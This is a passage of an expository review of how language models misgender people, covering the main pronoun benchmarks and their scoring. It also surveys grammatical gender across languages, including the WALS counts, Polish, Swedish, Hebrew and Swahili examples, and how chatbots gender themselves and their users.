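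The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that all three mechanisms exist. When binding was the only influence in the formula, the similarity was still between 0.70 and 0.98, so a formula can score high on this measure even if it leaves out two of the mechanisms. The formula also had three weights each for recency and stereotype, one per pronoun, but only one weight for binding, which gave binding less room to improve the fit.

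A further experiment shows the competition more directly. Attention heads are model components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. In one Qwen model, switching off a single head that seemed to copy the most recent pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 items. The model evidently had the information to choose the correct pronoun, but the copied pronoun was overriding it. But in some other models, switching off similar heads lowered accuracy or had little effect. The experiments left out neopronouns because models rarely store them as single tokens.

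### Models that reason before answering

A model that works through a problem in writing could avoid some of these errors by noting that the technician goes by "they" before it fills the gap. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this idea on six pairs of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair included an original model and a version that the company DeepSeek had trained further on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. Three of the six test sets measured whether models could find the person a pronoun refers to, and the other three, from MISGENDERED and RUFF, measured whether they could supply the right pronoun.

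The versions with reasoning training did better on all six sets, with an average relative gain of 31%, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 65.5%. In one transcript, a model had to fill in a missing pronoun for Elijah, whose pronouns are "ae/aer/aer". It reasoned by analogy with "him" and "them" and correctly chose "aer". Of 116 answers that became correct after the training, 78% came with reasoning that looked plausible, although some of it relied on gender stereotypes.

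Most of the improved models were still only slightly better than chance at items with two people, where choosing randomly between their pronouns would be right half the time. Some of the gain also had little to do with pronouns. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, so they often gave incomplete answers or put an article in the gap. The extra training corrected that. Llama-3.3-70B, the only original model that could already follow instructions, got worse after it on MISGENDERED and on the RUFF items about one person.

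These were fairly small open models, and the results may not apply to the largest commercial ones. But they show that reasoning training doesn't reliably teach a model to use a pronoun it has just read.

### Rewriting everyday texts

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to summarise or rewrite a text than to fill gaps in sentences. ProText represents this use with a collection of 640 short texts. Kotek and colleagues had 100 people in Ireland, India and the United States write them in the style of messages, emails and notes, with slang, sarcasm and spelling mistakes. Each text has one main character, identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and refers to that person as "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun.

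GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once as comedy. Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified the pronouns in the results, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main character less than 5% of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she", following stereotypes as they did with nurses and doctors. For jobs with no strong gender stereotype, they chose "he" more often than "she".

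The figure of under 5% mostly describes easy cases. Kotek and colleagues left out combinations such as a typically female name with "he", because the writers found them confusing. Only 40 of ProText's 640 texts have a pronoun that goes against a stereotype, and all 40 concern jobs, such as a firefighter who goes by "she". ProText therefore can't show how often these models would misgender Katherine, whose name and pronouns suggest different genders.

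However, the models added pronouns most often for people identified by a title or family relationship, so the high rate of added pronouns partly reflects changes that many readers would accept, such as "she" for "Mrs. Thompson". The results for people identified by job or name are better evidence that the models assume gender.

Some errors with "they" involved no gendered word. One text said of a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, "They seem fine", and Gemini's rewrite referred to "the Jacksons". This doesn't misgender Mr. Jackson, but it changes one person into a family. A test that only looks for "he" and "she" would miss this error, as would one that only checks whether "they" is still there.

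### How far to trust the scores

Subramonian and colleagues checked whether the two scoring methods give the same results. They adapted MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF so that both methods could score the same items, and tested six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. The methods conflicted on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of items about people who go by "xe".

Two methods can agree on four items in five by chance. If each method passes a model on 90% of items, and their failures are unrelated, they will still agree 82% of the time. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation that accounts for chance agreement, on which 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun on MISGENDERED, and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.76 on TANGO.

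The difference probably comes from who wrote the sentences. In the adapted version of TANGO, the researchers made the gaps in the model's own text, so they compared probabilities in sentences that the model was likely to produce. Researchers wrote the sentences in MISGENDERED, and a model might never write anything like them. Mixtral-8x22B, for instance, chose "xe" correctly on every MISGENDERED item when the researchers compared probabilities, but it didn't always use "xe" correctly in its own writing.

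Checking the text a model writes for misgendering is closer to ordinary use, but a simple program does it badly. Two of the researchers labelled 2,400 outputs by hand and found that the program sometimes missed a wrong pronoun because a correct one came first. The program also ignores whom a pronoun refers to, so the researchers left out all the RUFF items that mention two people, which models do worst on.

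Unlike the hand labels, the automatic scores also don't show when a model avoids pronouns or adds gendered words such as "girl". The program counts a missing pronoun as correct, so a model that avoided all pronouns could get a perfect score for people who go by "xe". Models added gendered words more often in MISGENDERED, where people have names, than in RUFF, where they have only jobs.

When the researchers filled the gap with the correct pronoun and let the model continue, it used the right pronoun more consistently than when it had to supply the first one itself. Errors may therefore be most likely when a model first mentions a person, and a correct start makes later errors less likely.

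The 20.2% measures how often the methods conflicted, not how often models misgendered people, and it comes from other models, so it can't be subtracted from the 97% for GPT-4o and Claude. The conflict does show that a score on gap-filling can't replace a score on free writing. The 97% is good evidence that these two chatbots could usually supply a stated pronoun when a short text about one person called for it. Their rate of misgendering in emails or meeting notes could be higher or lower than 3%, depending on how many people the text mentions, whether their names match their pronouns, and whether the text states their pronouns.

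Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model on the kind of text it will produce in use. For a program that summarises meetings, this would mean using transcripts with several speakers, including some whose pronouns differ from those their names suggest, and having people check every gendered word in the summaries and whom it refers to. This takes far more work than comparing probabilities, so it will cover fewer cases. A developer could compare probabilities first to find weak spots, such as a particular pronoun set or type of name, and have the readers focus on those.

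## Grammatical gender and how many languages have it

English grammar marks a person's gender almost only on pronouns, so English-language tests of misgendering can focus on them. Russian also marks it on past-tense verbs, and Italian marks it on articles and adjectives. Finnish and Turkish grammar doesn't mark it at all.

The usual reference for these differences is the *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS), an online atlas that compares grammatical features across languages. It lists 112 of 257 languages, or 44%, as having grammatical gender. That figure depends on a strict definition that leaves out some ways a language can express a person's gender.

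### Agreement as the criterion

Greville Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, which is chapter 30 of WALS, defines gender by agreement, a change in the form of one word that depends on another. A language has a gender system only if different types of noun require different forms in other words. Corbett illustrates this with three Russian sentences:

- *Žurnal ležal na stole.* ("The magazine lay on the table.")
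- *Kniga ležala na stole.* ("The book lay on the table.")
- *Pis'mo ležalo na stole.* ("The letter lay on the table.")

In Russian, the verb "lay" is *ležal* when its subject is "magazine", *ležala* when it is "book" and *ležalo* when it is "letter". All three subjects are singular and the tense is the same, so the difference must come from the type of noun. Linguists call the "magazine" type masculine because nouns for men and boys, such as *mal'čik* ("boy"), take the same verb form. The "book" type is feminine because it includes nouns such as *sestra* ("sister"), and the "letter" type is neuter.

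Evidence that a language has grammatical gender has to come from outside the noun, in words that agree with it. Many feminine nouns in Russian end in *-a*, as *kniga* and *sestra* do. *Djadja* ("uncle") also ends in *-a*, but it takes masculine verb forms such as *ležal* ("was lying"), so it is masculine. Corbett (2014), in *The Expression of Gender*, says that no amount of marking on a noun can prove that a language has gender.

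A language can have separate words for males and females without having grammatical gender. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has *tádà* for a boy or son and *férò* for a girl or daughter, but no other word in the sentence changes to match, so Kanuri has no gender system. English "poet" and "poetess" are a similar pair. Corbett excludes such pairs because vocabularies contain many similar contrasts, such as between concrete and abstract nouns, and nobody treats those as grammatical categories. The words still have lexical gender, so a model that calls a girl *tádà* has misgendered her, even though the atlas lists languages like Kanuri as having no gender.

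The criterion also excludes classifiers, words that sort nouns into kinds, often when people count things. English has something similar in "eighty head of cattle". Kibort and Corbett point out in *Gender* that almost all languages have some grammatical means of dividing up their nouns, and gender is only one of them. Speakers add a classifier to suit the noun, whereas gender changes the form of words already in the sentence. A few languages, including Tariana in Brazil, have both.

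English is a borderline case, because only its pronouns agree in gender. Corbett, like most scholars of agreement, counts the link between "the girl" and a later "she" as agreement, so English qualifies as a gender language. Counting such languages hardly affects the worldwide figures, because few languages show gender only in pronouns. Apart from English, Corbett names only Defaka, a language of the Niger Delta. Most research on misgendering by language models has started from English, whose gender system is very unusual.

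English pronouns follow people's ideas about sex as well as sex itself. In another chapter of *The Expression of Gender*, McConnell-Ginet notes that speakers call boats and cars "she", and some call every dog "he" and every cat "she". McConnell-Ginet therefore prefers the term "notional gender" to the traditional "natural gender", which suggests that biology alone determines the pronoun.

### The count in WALS

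The table shows how many languages in the atlas have each number of genders.

| Number of genders | Languages | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 56% |
| Two | 50 | 19% |
| Three | 26 | 10% |
| Four | 12 | 5% |
| Five or more | 24 | 9% |

These figures add up to 257, but Corbett's text has 256 languages, 144 of them without gender. The table in an earlier version of the chapter also has 144, so someone evidently added a language without gender to the data and didn't update the text. The difference is too small to matter, but it explains why other authors quote different totals.

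Languages with grammatical gender most often have two genders. French and Spanish have two, while German, Icelandic and Russian have three. Four-gender systems are particularly common in the north-eastern Caucasus. Mountain Arapesh in Papua New Guinea has 13 genders, and the Nigerian variety of Fula has around 20, depending on the dialect.

Languages with grammatical gender cluster by family and region. Most European languages have gender, as do some Indo-European languages of South Asia, such as Hindi and Marathi. The Dravidian languages of southern India usually have it too. In Africa, gender is common in several families, including Afro-Asiatic, to which Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic and Hausa belong. Gender is absent from most of Asia and the Pacific, and only a minority of languages in the Americas have it.

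Gender is common in the largest language family, Niger-Congo, and rare in the second largest, Austronesian. Niger-Congo has almost 1,500 languages, and only three of the 23 in the sample (Ewe, Igbo and Yoruba) have lost gender. Austronesian has about 1,250, and of the 21 in the sample only Tagalog has any gender, which it partly borrowed from Spanish. Together these families account for well over a third of the world's roughly 7,000 languages but only 44 of the 257 in the sample. Weighting them by their number of languages would probably not change the overall percentage much, because Niger-Congo would raise it and Austronesian would lower it.

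A count of languages also gives Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak, the same weight as Archi, which about a thousand people speak in Dagestan. For a developer deciding where misgendering could affect the most people, the number of speakers matters more. Corbett gives no total for speakers but notes that they too are substantially split between languages with and without gender. English, Spanish, Hindi, French, Russian, Portuguese and German all have gender, while a substantial share of the world's population speaks Mandarin or Cantonese, which have none.

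### How nouns get their gender

A language can have grammatical gender without separating men from women. Corbett's *Sex-based and non-sex-based gender systems* (WALS chapter 31) explains that every gender system has a semantic core, meaning that the nouns in at least some genders have something in common. In most systems that core is sex. In the rest it is some form of animacy, such as a division between living and non-living things or between humans and everything else.

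According to Linglib's *Gender and Noun Class Typology*, part of a software library that encodes the atlas's data, 84 of the 112 gender languages have a sex-based system. That leaves 28 with a system based on animacy, but the figure in Linglib's text is 25, which doesn't fit the atlas's totals.

Eastern Ojibwa, an Algonquian language of Ontario, is one of the 28. Its two genders are animate and inanimate, so a noun for a man and a noun for a woman have the same gender. Dahlstrom (1995) reports that most linguists describe Algonquian gender as a core based on animacy plus many exceptional nouns that are grammatically animate. On one account Dahlstrom discusses, culture-specific associations link some of these exceptions to the core, and speakers have to learn each link separately.

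In *Systems of Gender Assignment* (chapter 32), Corbett asks how speakers know which gender a noun has. In 53 languages, speakers can tell the gender of all or nearly all nouns from meaning alone. In the other 59 gender languages, they also rely on the noun's form. No known language relies on form alone.

Kannada, a Dravidian language of southern India, has a particularly simple gender system. Nouns for male humans are masculine, nouns for female humans are feminine, and nearly everything else is neuter, including dogs and infants. The exceptions are gods, demons and heavenly bodies, which is why *candra* ("moon") is masculine. Bininj Gun-Wok, in northern Australia, also assigns gender by meaning, but its rules are much harder to state. Its "vegetable" gender covers plants, fire, song, boats, planes and cars. Honey is masculine or vegetable depending on the type.

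A noun's meaning is often not enough to determine its gender. In Russian, the word for a chair (*stul*) is masculine, a stool (*taburetka*) is feminine and an armchair (*kreslo*) is neuter, and no difference in meaning explains this. Gender in Russian usually depends on which of four main patterns of case endings a noun follows. One pattern goes with masculine, two with feminine and one with neuter. In Qafar, spoken in Ethiopia and Djibouti, the sound of the noun is enough to determine its gender. A noun that ends in an accented vowel is feminine, like *karmà* ("autumn"), and any other noun is masculine, like *gilàl* ("winter").

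When a noun's meaning and form suggest different genders, meaning normally determines its gender. The Qafar word *abbà* ("father") is masculine, although its final accented vowel would otherwise make it feminine. Russian *djadja* ("uncle") is masculine despite having the endings of a feminine noun.

This ranking matters for misgendering because, in a sex-based system, nouns that specify a man or a woman nearly always have the matching gender, so readers have good reason to treat a feminine verb or adjective as information about the person. Nouns such as Italian *la persona*, which is feminine whoever it refers to, are exceptions. A model that puts the wrong article before "stool" makes a grammatical error that has nothing to do with people, but one that puts a feminine adjective after a man's name misgenders him.

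### Many noun classes, none for men or women

Bantu languages, a large branch of Niger-Congo, have some of the most elaborate agreement in the world and usually no division between male and female. Swahili is the best-known example. Linglib describes its classes as covering such things as humans, plants and tools, each with its own prefixes. Nouns for people typically begin with *m-* in the singular and *wa-* in the plural, and nouns for tools with *ki-* and *vi-*. Other words in the sentence then change to match:

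- *Mtoto mdogo ameanguka.* ("The small child has fallen.")
- *Watoto wadogo wameanguka.* ("The small children have fallen.")
- *Kisu kidogo kimeanguka.* ("The small knife has fallen.")

The adjective "small" is *mdogo*, *wadogo* or *kidogo*, and the beginning of the verb changes too. This is agreement, like the Russian verb endings, so it counts as gender by Corbett's criterion. But the sentence about the child doesn't indicate whether the child is a boy or a girl, and the adjective and verb would be the same if the subject were *mwanamke* ("woman") or *mwanamume* ("man"). In WALS, Corbett classes Swahili, like Russian, as a language in which a noun's meaning and form both determine its gender.

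Many linguists say "noun class" instead of "gender" for systems like this one, but Corbett treats the difference as mostly one of tradition. Kannada and Godoberi, a language of the Caucasus, both assign nouns to three groups by similar rules, but scholars traditionally call the groups "genders" in Kannada and "noun classes" in Godoberi.

The two traditions also count differently. The older Bantu tradition treats the *m-* of "child" and the *wa-* of "children" as two classes. Corbett counts them as one gender because they mark the singular and plural of the same nouns. A typical Bantu language has seven to ten genders by this method, compared with about twenty noun classes in the older tradition.

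Sitaram and colleagues, whose study of misgendering covered 42 languages and dialects, call the absence of Bantu languages "a glaring omission" and mention that Swahili has up to 18 noun classes. The omission matters because tens of millions of people speak these languages. Swahili's noun classes don't distinguish men from women, so a model writing in Swahili would misgender someone mainly by choosing a wrong noun, such as *mwanamke* ("woman") for a man. Translating from Swahili into English is harder. *Ameanguka* on its own can mean "he has fallen" or "she has fallen", so a translator without further context has to write "they" or guess.

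The number of genders in a language is therefore a poor measure of how easily a model can misgender someone in it. A better measure would account for both whether the language distinguishes men from women and how many words in an ordinary sentence mark that distinction.

### What the count leaves out

The WALS figure describes only the core of each system. Corbett deliberately leaves out complications such as subgenders, genders with very few members, and hybrid nouns. A subgender is a division within a gender that affects only a few forms. A hybrid noun, such as German *das Mädchen*, can take different genders in different parts of the sentence. Leaving these out makes sense for comparing whole systems, but hybrid nouns are important for studying misgendering because they show what speakers do when a word's gender conflicts with a person's.

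Small differences in method can also change the number considerably. Romanian adjectives have only two gender forms in the singular and two in the plural:

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| "good man" | *bărbat bun* | *bărbați buni* |
| "good film" | *film bun* | *filme bune* |
| "good woman" | *femeie bună* | *femei bune* |

In Romanian, the word for "film" takes the same agreement as "man" in the singular and "woman" in the plural. Because many nouns do this, Corbett counts them as a third gender. French has two or three such nouns, including *délice* ("delight"), which Corbett treats as exceptions. Linguists have traditionally been less strict with Batsbi, a language of the Caucasus. They often describe it as having eight genders, though three of these contain only about twenty nouns between them. Batsbi would have five genders if those nouns were treated as exceptions, and French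 would have three if *délice* and the others were counted as a gender.

The choice of which words to examine matters just as much. Krasnoukhova's *How many gender distinctions are realized within the NP?* covers South American languages and counts only gender shown within the noun phrase, meaning the noun and accompanying words such as articles and adjectives. Of the 98 languages with a known value, 78 had no gender, 14 had two genders and six had three. The share without gender, 80%, is much higher than the 56% in WALS. Gender may be less common in South America, but the narrower criterion also excludes languages that show gender only on verbs or pronouns, and so would exclude English.

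Grambank, a database released in 2023, avoids some of these problems by not counting genders. It covers more than 2,400 languages, about ten times as many as Corbett's sample, and describes each one's grammar through nearly 200 questions, most of them yes-or-no. One question, listed in the dataset *Kiel Corpus features*, is whether a language distinguishes gender in independent third-person pronouns. Other questions cover whether sex, animacy or shape helps determine a noun's class.

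This design suits research on misgendering better than a single number does. A researcher can look for languages in which sex affects agreement, or in which third-person pronouns are the same for everybody, without first deciding how many genders each language has. However, a yes to the question about sex doesn't indicate whether the difference shows on every adjective or only on a few words.

### Whether Polish has more than five genders

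Sitaram and colleagues use WALS in their introduction to show how much languages differ. They write that some languages, "such as Polish, distinguish between more than five genders", and cite Corbett's chapter and a map of its data.

The chapter can't support that claim, because its highest category is "five or more", which doesn't separate five genders from six. Polish also seems to be missing from Corbett's sample. CALS's *Features for Polish*, a copy of the WALS data on another website, lists dozens of features but gives no values for the three that Corbett's chapters cover, which are the number of genders, the basis of the system and the way nouns get their gender. In a different WALS chapter, Siewierska recorded gender distinctions in Polish pronouns but didn't count genders. Grambank also covers Polish, but the answers Koti gave in *Language Polish*, based on Oscar Swan's 2002 grammar,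 don't include a total either.

The figure has some support elsewhere. *Polish Gender, Subgender, and Quasi-Gender* (Swan, 2015) reviews more than half a century of attempts to count the genders of Polish, which have produced answers from three to nine or more. The forms of the adjective "good" show where much of the disagreement comes from. The nominative form marks the subject of a sentence, and the accusative mostly marks the object.

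| Type of noun | Nominative singular | Accusative singular | Nominative plural | Accusative plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine, men | *dobry* | *dobrego* | *dobrzy* | *dobrych* |
| Masculine, men (pejorative) | *dobry* | *dobrego* | *dobre* | *dobrych* |
| Masculine, animals | *dobry* | *dobrego* | *dobre* | *dobre* |
| Masculine, things | *dobry* | *dobry* | *dobre* | *dobre* |
| Feminine | *dobra* | *dobrą* | *dobre* | *dobre* |
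| Neuter | *dobre* | *dobre* | *dobre* | *dobre* |

The nominative singular alone gives the traditional three genders. The two accusative columns together give five, the number most specialists in Poland use. All four columns give six, because some contemptuous nouns for men do not take the special plural form *dobrzy*. Linguists who also consider which numerals go with a noun have counted nine.

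Swan argues that Polish has four genders: masculine, feminine, neuter and "masculine personal", the category for men. Swan and Corbett both treat the categories for animals and for contemptuous nouns as subgenders. WALS, the cited source, excludes subgenders by design, so it would probably list Polish with four genders. "More than five" is a defensible analysis of Polish, but it depends on counting subgenders.

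The dispute matters little for a single person. An adjective describing a man is *dobry* and one describing a woman is *dobra*, however many genders a linguist counts. The extra categories mainly divide masculine nouns into men, animals and things, so they don't give a nonbinary person any additional forms. They matter more for groups. The plural *dobrzy* is for men, while *dobre* is for women, animals and things. In one test sentence, a relative pronoun that refers to a group including a girl can take either the ordinary form or the masculine personal one, and Swan considers it a legitimate question whether feminine nouns for people are gradually becoming grammatically "personal".

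### Whether Swedish is "no longer gendered"

In a footnote, Sitaram and colleagues write that Swedish "is no longer gendered since it has two *grammatical* genders (common and neuter)", although it has the pronouns *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she"). By Corbett's criterion, this is a contradiction, because a language with two grammatical genders has a gender system, whatever those genders are based on.

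Swedish articles agree with the gender of the noun. AX Semantics, a company that makes text-generation software, gives two examples in its documentation: *det nya huset* ("the new house"), where the noun is neuter, and *den nya tröjan* ("the new sweater"), where it is common. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* cover a collection of Swedish sentences with grammatical labels, in which 31% of all words and punctuation marks have a gender label. The label is either common or neuter, and it appears on articles, adjectives and pronouns as well as nouns.

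The footnote makes more sense as a statement about people. The old masculine and feminine merged into the common gender, so standard Swedish nouns no longer separate men from women. *Den nya läkaren* ("the new doctor") has the same article and adjective whatever the doctor's gender. It would be more accurate to say that Swedish has lost the masculine–feminine distinction in its nouns but still has grammatical gender.

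Even that leaves out the pronouns, which Corbett would count as agreement. Josefsson, in *Semantic and grammatical genders in Swedish*, describes gender based on meaning and gender based on grammar as independent dimensions that interact. The Swedish word for "doctor" has common gender, but a speaker referring back to the doctor uses *han* ("he") or *hon* ("she"). Grambank allows for this with separate questions for pronouns, and Rey, Skirgård and Lesage, in *Language Swedish*, used two detailed Swedish grammars to answer its questions. A model writing in Swedish can leave a doctor's gender open until it needs a pronoun, and can then use the gender-neutral *hen*.

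## Gender marking for the speaker, the listener and third parties

Grammar distinguishes the speaker (first person, "I"), the listener (second person, "you") and third parties (third person, "he", "she", "they"). English marks gender almost only in the third person, so a chatbot writing English mostly risks misgendering the people it writes about. In Hebrew or Polish, it can also misgender the user, and it often has to choose a gender for itself.

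### Which pronouns distinguish gender

Siewierska's *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns* (WALS chapter 44) sorts 378 languages by which of their pronouns distinguish gender. It covers only independent pronouns, which are separate words such as "she", and leaves out verb endings.

| Where pronouns distinguish gender | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Third person, plus first or second | 18 | 5% |
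| Third person only, singular and plural | 42 | 11% |
| Third person singular only | 61 | 16% |
| First or second person only | 2 | under 1% |
| Third person plural only | 1 | under 1% |
| Nowhere | 254 | 67% |

English is one of the 61 languages in the third row. Only 20 languages, about 5% of the sample, distinguish gender in a word for "I", "we" or "you". Hausa, spoken in Nigeria and Niger, uses *kai* for "you" when the listener is a man and *ke* when the listener is a woman. Ngala, spoken in Papua New Guinea, distinguishes gender in its words for both "you" and "I".

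In Iraqw, a language spoken in Tanzania, the word for "you" is *kúung* for a man and *kíing* for a woman, but *inós* means both "he" and "she". This is almost the reverse of English. An Iraqw speaker can therefore choose the wrong pronoun for the listener but not for a third party. Such languages are rare. In 1963 the linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed that any language with gender in the first person also has it in the second or third, and Siewierska knows of few exceptions.

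These categories are only a rough guide to where misgendering can happen. The one language in the fifth row, Dagaare in Ghana, has one word for "they" when it refers to humans and another for everything else, a distinction that doesn't separate men from women. Spanish first- and second-person pronouns mark gender only in the plural, as in *nosotros* and *nosotras* ("we"). The words for "I" and singular "you" have no gender, so a model chatting with a Spanish speaker won't misgender them through pronouns alone.

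### Verbs, adjectives and polite address

A language without gendered pronouns can still require speakers to reveal their gender. Hindi has the same words for "he" and "she", but many of its verb forms agree with the subject's gender, even when the subject is "I". A man says *maĩ Melbourne mẽ rahtā hū̃* ("I live in Melbourne"), while a woman replaces *rahtā* with *rahtī*. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Queering Hindi as a foreign language*, a university teacher describes a nonbinary student who noticed this in first-year Hindi and asked how they could talk about themselves.

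Verbs can also mark the speaker's gender in some tenses but not others, and those tenses differ between languages. A phrase that avoids marking gender in one language may therefore mark it in another. A Polish chatbot can write *myślę* ("I think") without choosing a gender, but for "I found" it must write *znalazłem* (masculine) or *znalazłam* (feminine). In Hebrew, "I think" is *ani khoshev* (masculine) or *ani khoshevet* (feminine), while *matzati* ("I found") is the same for everybody.

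Adjectives often agree with the speaker or the listener too. "Ready" in Polish is *gotowy* (masculine) or *gotowa* (feminine), and "tired" in Spanish is *cansado* or *cansada*. Politeness can add more gendered words. Polish speakers address a friend as *ty*, which has no gender, but a stranger as *pan* ("sir") or *pani* ("madam"). A bank's chatbot that addresses customers formally in Polish therefore has more chances to misgender them than one that uses *ty*.

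### One sentence in five languages

The English sentence "I am ready, you are tired, and your doctor has arrived" mentions a speaker, a listener and a third party without indicating anyone's gender. The table shows it in four other languages, with the masculine form before the feminine wherever the speaker has to choose.

| Language | Sentence | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | *Hazırım, yorgunsun ve doktorun geldi.* | 0 |
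| Spanish | *Estoy listo/lista, estás cansado/cansada y tu médico/médica ha llegado.* | 3 |
| Polish | *Jestem gotowy/gotowa, jesteś zmęczony/zmęczona i twój/twoja lekarz/lekarka przyszedł/przyszła.* | 5 |
| Hebrew | *Ani mukhan/mukhana, ata/at ayef/ayefa, ve-ha-rofe/ve-ha-rof'a shelkha/shelakh higia/higi'a.* | 6 |

The Turkish version, like the English, has no gendered words. The Spanish has one for each person: "ready" for the speaker, "tired" for the listener and "doctor" for the doctor. The Polish also has one each for the speaker and listener, but three for the doctor, because "your" and "arrived" agree with "doctor". In the Hebrew, one word depends on the speaker's gender, three on the listener's ("you", "tired" and "your") and two on the doctor's ("doctor" and "arrived").

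In the phrase "your doctor", the word for "your" has no gender in Spanish (*tu*), agrees with the doctor's gender in Polish (*twój* or *twoja*), and depends on the listener's gender in Hebrew (*shelkha* or *shelakh*). A program that translates word by word between these languages can get "your" wrong even if it knows the gender of one of the two people.

A writer in Spanish, Polish or Hebrew has to decide the gender of three people, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the sentence. Polish and Hebrew mark these three decisions on more than three words, so one wrong decision shows up in more places. If the Polish speaker politely addresses a stranger, the number of gendered words rises from five to six, and three of them depend on the listener.

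The doctor is a partial exception because the Polish noun *lekarz* is masculine. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) explains that masculine Polish nouns for people can refer to men or women, whereas feminine ones refer only to women. A reader who sees *lekarz* therefore can't be certain that the doctor is a man. "I am ready" doesn't have this ambiguity, because a woman who says *jestem gotowy* about herself has used the wrong form.

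Hebrew writing and speech don't always show the same gender distinctions. Writers normally leave out vowel marks, so *shelkha* and *shelakh* are spelled the same but sound different. The two forms of "arrived" sound the same, but the feminine has an extra letter. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), which presents a program for labelling Hebrew grammar, points out that many masculine and feminine verbs share a spelling. The program has to infer which one the writer meant, and its developers warn that it may rely on stereotypes about men and women. Software that reads Hebrew aloud also has to pronounce either *shelkha* or *shelakh*, even if the writer never decided between them.

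### How a model addresses the user

A chatbot can talk with a user in English for hours without attributing a gender to them, but in Hebrew or Arabic it may do so in its first line. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic language models, includes a list of ways to ask "How are you?" In Egyptian Arabic the question is *izzayak* to a man and *izzayik* to a woman. The two are spelled the same without vowel marks, so a text chatbot can ask this without showing which gender it has assumed. A voice assistant has to pronounce one or the other. A text chatbot also shows its choice if it uses another common Egyptian greeting, *ʿāmil ēh* (to a man) or *ʿāmla ēh* (to a woman), because the two forms are spelled differently.

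When a model doesn't know the listener's gender, it usually picks the masculine. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) reports this for several models translating English sentences that didn't specify gender. One model, a 2024 version of Command R, often picked the feminine instead. The researchers suggest that this may be a way of reducing bias, but a feminine form also assumes the listener's gender and only changes which users the model misgenders.

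Users of these languages also give a model grammatical clues about their gender that English speakers don't. Someone who writes *byłam u lekarza* ("I was at the doctor's") in Polish uses a feminine verb for themselves, so a chatbot can reply with feminine forms. But a nonbinary speaker may have chosen the feminine only because they had no better option in the grammar. Nonbinary Hebrew speakers may face the same problem, since Hebrew has masculine and feminine forms of address but no neutral one, according to The Jewish Independent's *Hebrew is changing to become compatible with gender justice*.

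Experiments in Hebrew suggest that the form of address matters even when no person is speaking. In one, described in *Do gendered languages fail women in math?*, researchers varied the grammatical gender used to address people taking a maths test. When women were addressed in the feminine and men in the masculine, the gap between their scores was a third smaller than when everyone was addressed in the masculine. Women addressed in the masculine also spent less time on the test and agreed more that science is for men. The effects were strongest among people who had learned Hebrew early in childhood.

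In December 2009, Israel's university entrance test switched from addressing candidates in the masculine singular to the masculine plural, which Hebrew speakers hear as more neutral. VoxEU's *Gender neutral language and gender disparities* compares thousands of candidates before and after the change and reports that women's results improved and men's did not get worse. *האם השפה העברית מכשילה נשים?* ("Does the Hebrew Language Fail Women?"), which reports five experiments, likewise found that women did best when addressed in the masculine plural.

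These studies have an advantage over surveys about misgendering because the researchers or examiners changed the wording, and the test-takers didn't choose which version they saw. A printed instruction is also more like a chatbot's message than a colleague's remark is. However, the studies measured women's test performance, not how transgender or nonbinary users feel when a chatbot uses the wrong form. A single test also differs from a long conversation in which the error recurs.

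### How a model refers to itself

A language model has no gender identity, so no verb ending can misgender it, but it still has to use a gendered ending when it writes "I have found the error" in Polish. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that models have no stable grammatical "I" and therefore often copy the user's gender or switch between forms. The article's measurements cover how models split Polish words into tokens, not how often they copy or switch gender. Copying the user's gender makes sense for forms that describe the user, but it gives a model no reason to use feminine forms for itself when the user is a woman.

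PLLuM is a family of Polish models funded by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the guidelines its developers gave to the people who wrote example answers for training. When the model refers to itself, it should preferably use wording that reveals no gender. If it can't, it uses the masculine, because the Polish word *model* is masculine. It switches to the feminine if the user asks or if it is playing a role that requires it.

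The rule is clear and gives users a say, but the grammatical reason for defaulting to the masculine is weak. The Polish term for "artificial intelligence", *sztuczna inteligencja*, is feminine, so the same reasoning could have led to a feminine default.

Pęzik and colleagues also print a Polish email in the style of GPT-4, to show how English influences its writing. The email asks a professor for an appointment. For "I would like", it gives both the feminine *chciałabym* and the masculine *chciałbym*, separated by a slash, so that the sender can delete the wrong one. But it opens with *Szanowny Panie Profesorze*, which addresses the professor as a man. Unless the user had specified the professor's gender, this is an assumption.

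The gender a model uses for itself can affect how people treat it. Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, gave 13 college women in Lahore a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about menstrual health in Roman Urdu (Urdu in the Latin alphabet). The designers hadn't given the chatbot a gender, but it referred to itself with feminine verbs such as *karungi* ("I will do"). One participant hesitated to ask personal questions at first, but asked freely once she noticed the feminine verbs and "found out that it was a female."

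The researchers connect her relief to religious norms of modesty and to a strong preference among Pakistani women for female gynaecologists. Their evidence for the verb's effect comes mostly from this one participant, and several others called the chatbot a machine, a robot or AI. Her trust rested on a misunderstanding, because the verb's ending did not indicate who would read her messages. A masculine ending, which the model could equally well have produced, might have stopped her from asking about her health.

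Users can assign a chatbot a gender even when its grammar doesn't mark one. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025) says that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male, though they can perceive it as female when a description emphasises abilities they associate with women, such as emotional support. In Polish or Urdu, the gendered verb forms a model uses for itself can confirm or contradict that impression.

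### Guessing the speaker's gender from a voice

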